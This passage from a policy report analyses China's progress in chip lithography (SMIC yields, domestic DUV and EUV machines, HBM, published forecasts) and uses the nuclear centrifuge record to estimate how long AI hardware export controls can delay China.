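SMIC makes these chips with imported DUV machines. It prints the finest layers in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. Each pass has to line up with the last, so the work is slow and errors accumulate.

This lowers the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Industry insiders put the yield for chips made this way at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). At that yield, SMIC would have to process twice as many wafers as a manufacturer with the usual yield to get the same number of working chips of the same size. The 40% figure is unofficial, and yields usually improve with practice.

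The next generation of chips, at 5 nm, looks worse for SMIC. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed estimates attributed to institutional investors that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 33%. If TSMC's yield is the usual 80%, each working chip would cost SMIC up to 3.6 times as much (1.5 × 80 ÷ 33). In June 2026 Low and colleagues wrote that SMIC had apparently not yet reached a viable yield at 5 nm. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks China's chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

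Huawei is trying to get around this limit by changing the chip's design. It says a layout it calls LogicFolding raised the transistor density of its latest phone processor by 53.5%, and it aims to match the density of 1.4 nm chips by 2031. The phone processor is on sale, so the method works in some form, but nobody outside Huawei has confirmed how much it would help a large accelerator.

China bought a great many DUV machines while it could. Its fabs now have at least 340, by one estimate that the Hindustan Times cites, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Over half of them therefore arrived after the Dutch government announced its restrictions on the best models, either because the restrictions left other capable models on sale or because buyers rushed to beat them. ASML's accounts fit with a rush. Chinese customers made up about 15% of its equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024,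 then 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. (Low and colleagues give a count of about 180 machines imported between 2021 and 2024, which may cover a narrower range of models.)

The ASML machines already in China give more protection against export controls than a stock of steel or magnets would, because a fab can keep using them for years. They need maintenance and spare parts, so output would presumably suffer if ASML had to stop servicing them. But Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, expects that a Chinese toolmaker would take over the work, hire ASML's local staff and dismantle some of the machines to learn from them.

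Three people with knowledge of China's efforts told Reuters that export restrictions had nonetheless slowed its progress towards self-sufficiency for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. They did not quantify the delay.

### Chinese DUV machines and imported photoresist

Chinese companies have replaced other foreign chipmaking tools faster than lithography machines. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of all chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. YMTC, which makes storage memory, bought about half its equipment from American companies before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

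Lithography machines have been much harder to replace. The state-backed company SMEE began work on DUV machines in 2002 and had a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011, but Low and colleagues found no commercial sales of it since. Fabs that could buy from ASML had little reason to risk their wafers on a worse machine. The controls have given SMIC more reason to try one, because it can no longer buy new immersion machines from ASML.

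In July 2026 another state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, which fabs have begun testing for 28 nm production (DIGITIMES, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). China reportedly plans to build about 20 more in 2027, whereas ASML makes about 130 machines a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). At 20 a year, China would take 17 years to replace its 340 imported machines. It does not have to replace them all, and it may build faster, but for now its fabs depend on imports for nearly all their capacity to print advanced chips.

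A Chinese machine would also need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which it prints the pattern. Low and colleagues put Chinese producers' share of photoresists for DUV machines below 1%, and write that Chinese companies have barely begun research on those for EUV. Japan is a major supplier, so it could still hold up production on a machine built entirely in China. The size of Chinese fabs' photoresist stocks is not public.

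### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the hardest of these dependencies to assess. The United States controls exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately from accelerators, and Huawei has responded by designing its own memory. Huawei's 950DT, which DeepSeek favours, has faster and larger memory than other versions of the 950.

Making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity is much harder than designing it. A manufacturer has to produce good memory chips, stack them and connect the layers, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. YMTC's progress with domestic tools is encouraging for China, but the company specialises in chips for long-term storage, and HBM uses a different kind of memory.

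The 60% price rise on the 950DT may be a sign that HBM is scarce. Huawei blamed a shortage of components, and memory is a major component of an accelerator. But memory prices had also been rising sharply worldwide, and low yields at SMIC could have limited the supply of processors. Neither China's output of HBM nor its remaining stock of foreign HBM is known with confidence, so it is unclear whether memory or SMIC's production limits how many Ascends Huawei can make.

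### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said the machine could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The team includes former ASML engineers, and the two people said that copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without them. The machine also depends on foreign parts. The team salvaged some from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries, and it is using restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. It has had particular trouble matching the optical systems that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype,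 but they can't supply a factory that builds dozens of machines a year.

In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited a light source for an EUV lithography machine, without switching it on, and claimed that 90% of the source's components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that it was three to five years from mass production. Its stated output is just over 15 watts. ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that commercial machines need about 500 watts.

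Even the 15 watts may overstate the light source's usable power. In *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measured the light where the tin plasma emits it, whereas ASML measures what is left after the mirrors have collected it. By ASML's measure, its early machines produced about 10 watts in 2007 and up to 11 in 2012, and chipmakers first used its EUV machines commercially in 2019. If China needed the same 7 to 12 years from 2026, it would reach commercial use between 2033 and 2038.

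### Forecasts and how they have fared

Low and colleagues made a more systematic version of this comparison. They forecast when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial production, which comes much later than a first working chip. One of their methods starts from the year China began and adds the time the world industry needed. The other matches China's 2025 prototypes to an old ASML model and adds the time ASML took from there.

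| Machine | Method | Starting year in China | Years added | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | Industry history | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | ASML's models | 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | Industry history | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | ASML's models | 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

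The two methods agree fairly well but are not independent, since both rest largely on the experience of one company. China could be faster than ASML because it knows which approach worked, has hired some of the people who developed it, and has a government willing to pay. It could also be slower, because ASML worked with the world's best chipmakers and with suppliers such as Zeiss that already led their fields, while China has to develop many such suppliers of its own at the same time. Low and colleagues treat the dates as a starting point and list these adjustments without settling on a final figure.

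Other forecasts cover different milestones, which explains some of the disagreement between them.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ASML's chief executive | China is 10 to 15 years behind | Too early to tell |
| September 2025 | Sources of the Financial Times | 28 nm DUV machines in mass production as early as 2027 | First five delivered, under test |
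| November 2025 | Investor data relayed by TrendForce | SMIC finishes developing 5 nm chips in 2025 | No viable yield by June 2026, apparently |
| December 2025 | Chinese government, per Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028 | None reported |
| March 2026 | Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030 | Not yet due |
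| September 2026 | UBS, a bank | Immersion DUV in high volume in two to five years, EUV unlikely within ten | Not yet due |

UBS expects large numbers of immersion machines by about 2031, while Low and colleagues put the 7 nm milestone in the mid-2030s. Both could be right, because a machine that prints 28 nm chips counts towards the first forecast but not the second. Patel's "pre-commercial" EUV machine also fits both forecasts, since ASML's machines were at that stage from 2006 to 2019 by Low and colleagues' reckoning.

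Too few of these forecasts can be checked yet to tell who forecasts well. Older Chinese plans mostly ran late. SMEE was supposed to build a DUV machine under a 2002 state programme but fell well short, and the government had to start again in 2008. The "Made in China 2025" plan included domestic EUV as a goal, and by 2025 China had a prototype built largely from foreign parts. Ahn Jin-ho, a professor at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalls the excitement over a Chinese DUV machine a few years ago and says he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

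Western analysts have sometimes underestimated China's progress. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, when the Shenzhen prototype was already producing light. He may still be right about commercial machines, but the prototype arrived years before many analysts had expected one. Aishengna delivered its first immersion DUV machines only a month after Low and colleagues found no evidence that SMEE had ever produced a commercial immersion machine.

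None of these forecasts covers HBM, so a date for lithography alone would not show when China could make accelerators without imports. Low and colleagues recommend ignoring announcements about lithography and watching whether chipmakers use Chinese lithography machines on real wafers. The five machines now under test at 28 nm provide the first good opportunity to check this.

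## What the centrifuge record implies for AI hardware controls

If centrifuges are any guide, controls on AI hardware will delay China by years but won't stop it. How many years depends partly on what the controlling states want. Controls meant to keep other countries ahead of China stay useful for as long as its chip shortage lasts, but controls meant to keep it from building a particular AI system stop being useful once it has enough chips for that system, even old ones. According to published forecasts, China could lack EUV machines into the late 2030s or beyond. A ban on the immersion DUV machines it can still buy might delay it by anywhere from zero to eleven years.

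### Buying before the refusal

Pakistan bought its first centrifuge parts about three years before suppliers organised against it, and Iran bought parts for almost twenty years before the UN ban. China also bought early, but with its suppliers' knowledge and often with their licences.

Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026) summarises a study by Nicholas Brown, a former American export control official, and Saif Khan, a former White House adviser. They estimate that Chinese-owned fabs have imported about 270 NXT:1980i machines, an older ASML immersion DUV model that can still print 7 nm chips. The fabs bought roughly two-thirds of the 270 in 2024 and 2025, after the Dutch government restricted better models, and spent more than $13 billion on them. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the 1980i in September 2024 but kept approving many sales.

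China's share of ASML's immersion shipments rose from 26% in 2022 to between 60% and 70% in the two years from early 2024. ASML has partly attributed its high Chinese sales in 2024 to a backlog of older orders. That is plausible for 2024, but it explains less well why Chinese fabs bought just as many 1980i machines in 2025. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, points to a gap in the rules, which barred only particular Chinese companies from buying advanced DUV machines.

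Brown and Khan estimate that one 1980i, in a fab with all the other equipment it needs, could support production of more than 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C. At that rate, if only a tenth of the 270 machines made AI chips, they could support 2.7 million a year. Brown and Khan want a complete ban on immersion machines, which gives them a reason to emphasise how much each one can do. But if they are even roughly right, there are already enough lithography machines for Huawei to meet current demand. Poor yields or a shortage of memory would be more likely to be limiting production, and blocking sales of more machines would then have little effect for some time.

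### Weaker substitutes and imported parts

SMIC makes up for its lack of EUV machines by printing the same layer several times, much as Iran made up for the weakness of the IR-1 centrifuge by building thousands of them. Chris Mack, a lithography expert quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, says that three exposures on an immersion machine cost about as much as one on an EUV machine, so EUV is cheaper for layers that need four or more. SMIC's method is therefore competitive at first but becomes less so as circuits shrink and need more exposures.

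It also produces chips that are already behind at launch. Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's finding that the Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it launched in late 2025, performed about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Some of that gap may come from Huawei's design rather than SMIC's machines.

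Weak chips are a worse handicap than weak centrifuges in one respect. Uranium enriched in an IR-1 is as good as uranium enriched in Urenco's best machine, and separate cascades can enrich it without exchanging data. Chips that train a large AI model together have to exchange data constantly, so a developer who replaces one good chip with several weak ones loses some of their combined computing power.

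China's dependence is also shifting from whole lithography machines to their parts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*, most components of the new Chinese machines are domestic, but some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have held back output. Iran's dependence on imported carbon fibre didn't help the states restricting exports much, because someone kept selling it to Iran. China's dependence on imported parts could help them more, since far fewer companies make precision parts for lithography machines than carbon fibre.

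A complete ban would cause a shortage now, but it would probably also shorten the time China needs to end it, because Chinese fabs would have to use domestic machines. As long as the fabs can buy from ASML, Chinese toolmakers get little of the practice they need. Montgomery asks whether exports can give suppliers leverage by making buyers dependent and discouraging them from developing their own technology.

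### A fixed amount of uranium and a moving frontier

According to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, the IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU as roughly the amount from which a state might make a weapon. At 90% enrichment, that is about 28 kg of uranium, which 6,700 IR-1s would take a year to produce on the assumptions used earlier for Natanz. Better centrifuges in other countries would not make the weapon weaker, and the uranium can be stored for as long as its owner wants.

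In AI, no fixed number of chips is enough. A developer with twice as many chips can train a larger model or serve more users, and still have a use for more. Chips also lose value as rivals get better ones. For a buyer trying to keep up with rivals, a stockpile of chips therefore offers protection for less time than a stockpile of centrifuge steel would, even if both would last equally long in a warehouse.

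Smuggling must also supply far more chips than centrifuge parts to make a difference. The 1,000 French bellows that got through to Pakistan could equip a useful part of a plant, whereas a thousand chips hardly matter to a country that needs millions. Chip smuggling has nonetheless reached that scale. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets after October 2022, and an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain over two million chips from TSMC.

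Lithography machines are much harder to smuggle than chips. The newest EUV model weighs 150 tonnes, costs $350 million and contains millions of components, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Its maker would also notice if someone asked for spare parts for a machine that was supposed to be elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect controls on the machines to outlast controls on the chips.

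### More complex machines and a stronger buyer

A P-2 centrifuge has roughly 100 different components. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers for its EUV machines, according to Low and colleagues. Copying an EUV machine should take much longer than learning to make centrifuge bellows.

Kemp argued that the basic centrifuge stayed the same while ordinary tools improved, until almost any country could build it. This argument applies better to immersion DUV than to EUV. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and had one that could print 7 nm chips by 2015, so China is trying to match a machine that is no longer the best. ASML is still improving its EUV machines, so China's first commercial model may be well behind the ones its rivals are using by then.

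China is a far stronger buyer than Pakistan or Iran. Acton estimates that developing a meaningful enrichment capability costs at least a few hundred million dollars. China's main state chip fund aims to spend $48 billion in its current phase. Lithography is one of its explicit targets, though much of the money will go to other parts of the industry. Bad management and a shortage of engineers, which explain much of the delay in Iran and Libya, should matter less in China.

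But China also has to compete with the best companies in the world, which Pakistan's engineers never had to do. ASML developed EUV with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and all three invested in it. SMIC's revenue was $8 billion in 2024, while TSMC's was $122 billion the following year. Analysts quoted in a news report on Euronext warn that making a handful of immersion machines is very different from making ones that work reliably over thousands of production runs. Pakistan and Iran had the same trouble moving from a few centrifuges to a plant, even though they didn't have to make a profit.

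### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad and take home a trained model, whereas a state has no comparable way to get weapon-grade uranium from rented foreign centrifuges. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chip controls rest on the assumption that someone can stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing or combining weaker chips. The controls themselves provide no way to stop either.

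Renting leaves the supplier with some control. Urenco supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as "black boxes", so the operators never learn the classified design. A customer who rents chips similarly uses the hardware without possessing it, and the owner can end the rental, though the customer may have finished training by then. A few months of access could be enough to train one model, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep renting. The American licensing rule of November 2026 should therefore do more to protect a lead than to prevent a single breakthrough.

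### Applying the delay formula to two lithography machines

The delay formula is T − L − C, where T is the time it takes to find a substitute for a part, L is the time until the programme needs the part, and C is the number of years its stock lasts after that. Immersion DUV and EUV machines are the two chip chokepoints with the best published forecasts of T.

If suppliers refuse all further sales of immersion DUV machines from the start of 2027, T is 2 to 5 years according to a UBS forecast reported by TrendForce, or 5 to 11 years according to Low and colleagues' dates for a machine that can print 7 nm chips. The best available figure for C is about three years. *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that two Chinese memory makers hold enough DUV machines to expand for that long. Other fabs may hold more or less.

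The estimate for EUV machines uses different assumptions. China has no stock of them, so C is zero. SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2023 and trying to develop 5 nm ones in 2025, and it would probably have needed EUV machines between those years. The Netherlands first blocked a sale in 2019, so L is four to six years. The short estimate of T uses the Chinese government's target of working chips by 2028 and insiders' expectation of 2030. The long estimate uses Low and colleagues' range of 2037 to 2044 for commercial production.

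Those values describe a threshold case, in which suppliers want to keep China from a fixed capability and China needs the machines only when its own plans require them. In the lead case, China has to match its rivals, so it needs each machine when they do. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV machines in 2020, so L falls to one year. A stock of DUV machines sized for China's own expansion plans may also be too small to match faster growth abroad. The table assumes, as an extreme, that this stock gives no protection.

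| Machine | Source of T | T in years | Delay, threshold case | Delay, lead case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | UBS | 2–5 | 0–2 | 2–5 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | Low and colleagues | 5–11 | 2–8 | 5–11 |
| EUV, first working chips | Chinese target and insiders | 9–11 | 3–7 | 8–10 |
| EUV, commercial production | Low and colleagues | 18–25 | 12–21 | 17–24 |

The DUV figures measure a delay to growth, because the machines already in China can keep printing chips. The UBS row is probably too low for AI chips, since it may include machines that can print only 28 nm circuits. The third row is also too low, because making a few working chips is not the same as having an industry. However, if memory or yield now limits production, L for immersion DUV would be more than zero and every DUV delay would be correspondingly shorter.

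Warning the buyer would also shorten the delay. If the Netherlands kept approving sales at the 2024 and 2025 rate during the MATCH Act's eight-month grace period for allies, Chinese fabs could buy another 60 machines, enough for about eight months of expansion.

### Denying a threshold or keeping a lead

In the threshold case, a control can stop being useful long before China replaces the machine. If the capability that worries other governments needs only a large number of 7 nm chips, the DUV machines already in China may be enough to make them, in which case a ban on new machines would cause no delay, whatever the value of T. Iran was in a similar position in 2025, when its IR-1s alone could have made enough uranium for a weapon. The EUV control would stay useful for longer if the capability needed much better chips.

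In the lead case, the control's useful lifetime continues after China builds its first commercial EUV machine, because China would still need a fleet. ASML has already shipped hundreds. Building 200 machines would take ten years at 20 a year, the rate China plans for immersion DUV machines in 2027. Production would presumably speed up, but Low and colleagues think China might want more than 100 machines a year. The control would gradually lose its value, much as controls on steel for the P-2 mattered less to Pakistan with each cascade it completed.

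Governments don't always say which of these aims they have, and the same control can succeed at one while failing at the other. For example, China could use many mediocre chips to pass every threshold other governments had set, and still be years behind in total computing power.

### What two years are worth

A delay of the same length matters more in a field that advances quickly. The capacity of Urenco's centrifuges rose from about 1 SWU a year to nearly 100 over roughly thirty years, or one doubling every four to five years. Huawei plans to double the computing power of its chips with each yearly generation.

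| Doubling time | Advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|
| 4.5 years, like Urenco's centrifuges | 1.4 times |
| 1 year, like Huawei's planned chips | 4 times |
| 6 months, invented for comparison | 16 times |

Being two years behind Urenco would have mattered little to Pakistan. If AI capabilities double every six months, however, a country two years behind is four doublings behind its rivals and is using systems they have long since replaced. A sixteenfold advantage on some measure of capability may not be worth sixteen times as much in practice.

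Rapid progress also works against the controls. As developers find more efficient methods, they need less computing to build a given system. If that amount halves every h years, and controls leave China with 1/R of the computing its rivals have, China can build the same system after

delay = h × log₂(R).

If R is 16, China is four years behind when the amount of computing needed halves every year, but two years behind when it halves every six months, even though the shortage of chips is the same. This calculation assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods as fast as anyone else, which seems reasonable for published research but less so for what companies keep secret.

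So when AI advances faster, each year of delay is worth more, but a given shortage of chips provides fewer years of it. The shorter delay hurts the controlling states in a threshold case, because they have less time to prepare before China reaches the capability. It matters less in a lead case, because if both sides' computing grows at the same rate, R stays at 16 and China remains two years behind for as long as the shortage lasts.

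### Arguments for short lifetimes

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that controls on nuclear materials worked because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, and that AI has no comparable input. The companies that dominate chipmaking have only a temporary lead, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Export controls therefore give a country only "a window of time" before its competitors catch up.

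The commentary's account of uranium is its weak point. Pakistan mined its own uranium and enriched it in its own centrifuges, so suppliers could not simply withhold the material and had to control machine parts. Many of those parts had several makers, whereas EUV machines have only one. The commentary is more convincing about delay, and the Office of Technology Assessment said much the same about nuclear controls in 1994. It also argues that AI's strategic value is continuous, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. This is one reason to support controls, since even a partial shortage of chips would do some good.

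In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw on CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. They argue that lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which weakens enforcement and tempts suppliers to defect, and that CoCom didn't keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The NSG's lists and the American chip rules have also grown. But a state can get a technology without getting enough of it. A few smuggled machine tools might be all a navy needs, while an AI industry needs millions of chips every year.

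Lewis, in *H200*, thinks American officials habitually underestimate both other countries' ability to develop substitutes and the damage controls do to American companies. He says, for example, that tighter controls on machine tools in the 1980s drove American makers out of business. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found the semiconductor controls did no harm to innovation. His point about substitutes is stronger, given how far SMIC has got with DUV machines. It has less force for EUV, where China, after seven years of being refused the machines, has built a prototype but produced no known working chip.

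*Mutually Assured Deregulation* expects any lead in AI to be short, and warns against accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits". But the paper is mainly about dropping safety rules to stay ahead, and a short lead could still help a government that used the time to work on safety. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also holds that hardware controls alone won't keep China from developing advanced AI further. Few supporters of the controls would disagree, except those who think the aim is to stop China altogether.

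### Arguments for long lifetimes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It credits export controls, including the NSG's, with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare, and argues that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do. The centrifuge record gives this argument some support for weak targets, such as the rogue actors the paper is concerned with. A small group trying to buy chips would be in a position more like Libya's than China's. But the record gives little reason to expect the same success against a country with its own chip industry. Catastrophes may also have been rare because few states wanted the weapons, which was not a result of export controls.

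Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the October 2022 controls the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for the most advanced chips. He expects governments to strengthen them step by step, with Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea cooperating. Governments did strengthen nuclear controls in this way, usually after a failure such as Iraq's secret programme. But they also relax controls when something else matters more to them, as the United States did with aid to Pakistan in the 1980s. Since Belfield wrote, the United States has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of accelerators to Chinese customers while tightening the rules on rented computing. A forecast of how long the chip controls will last has to allow for governments both tightening and relaxing them.

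Low and colleagues make the most detailed case for a long lifetime, arguing that anyone who expects Chinese EUV machines in the 2020s needs a strong justification. But China can skip some of ASML's dead ends, such as trying to make EUV light from xenon instead of tin. Low and colleagues also note that China will have increasingly capable AI systems to help with software, simulations and experiments, and they call the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty. If the effect is large and a control leaves China with enough computing to run good AI systems, those systems could help it build the machines that the control is meant to withhold.
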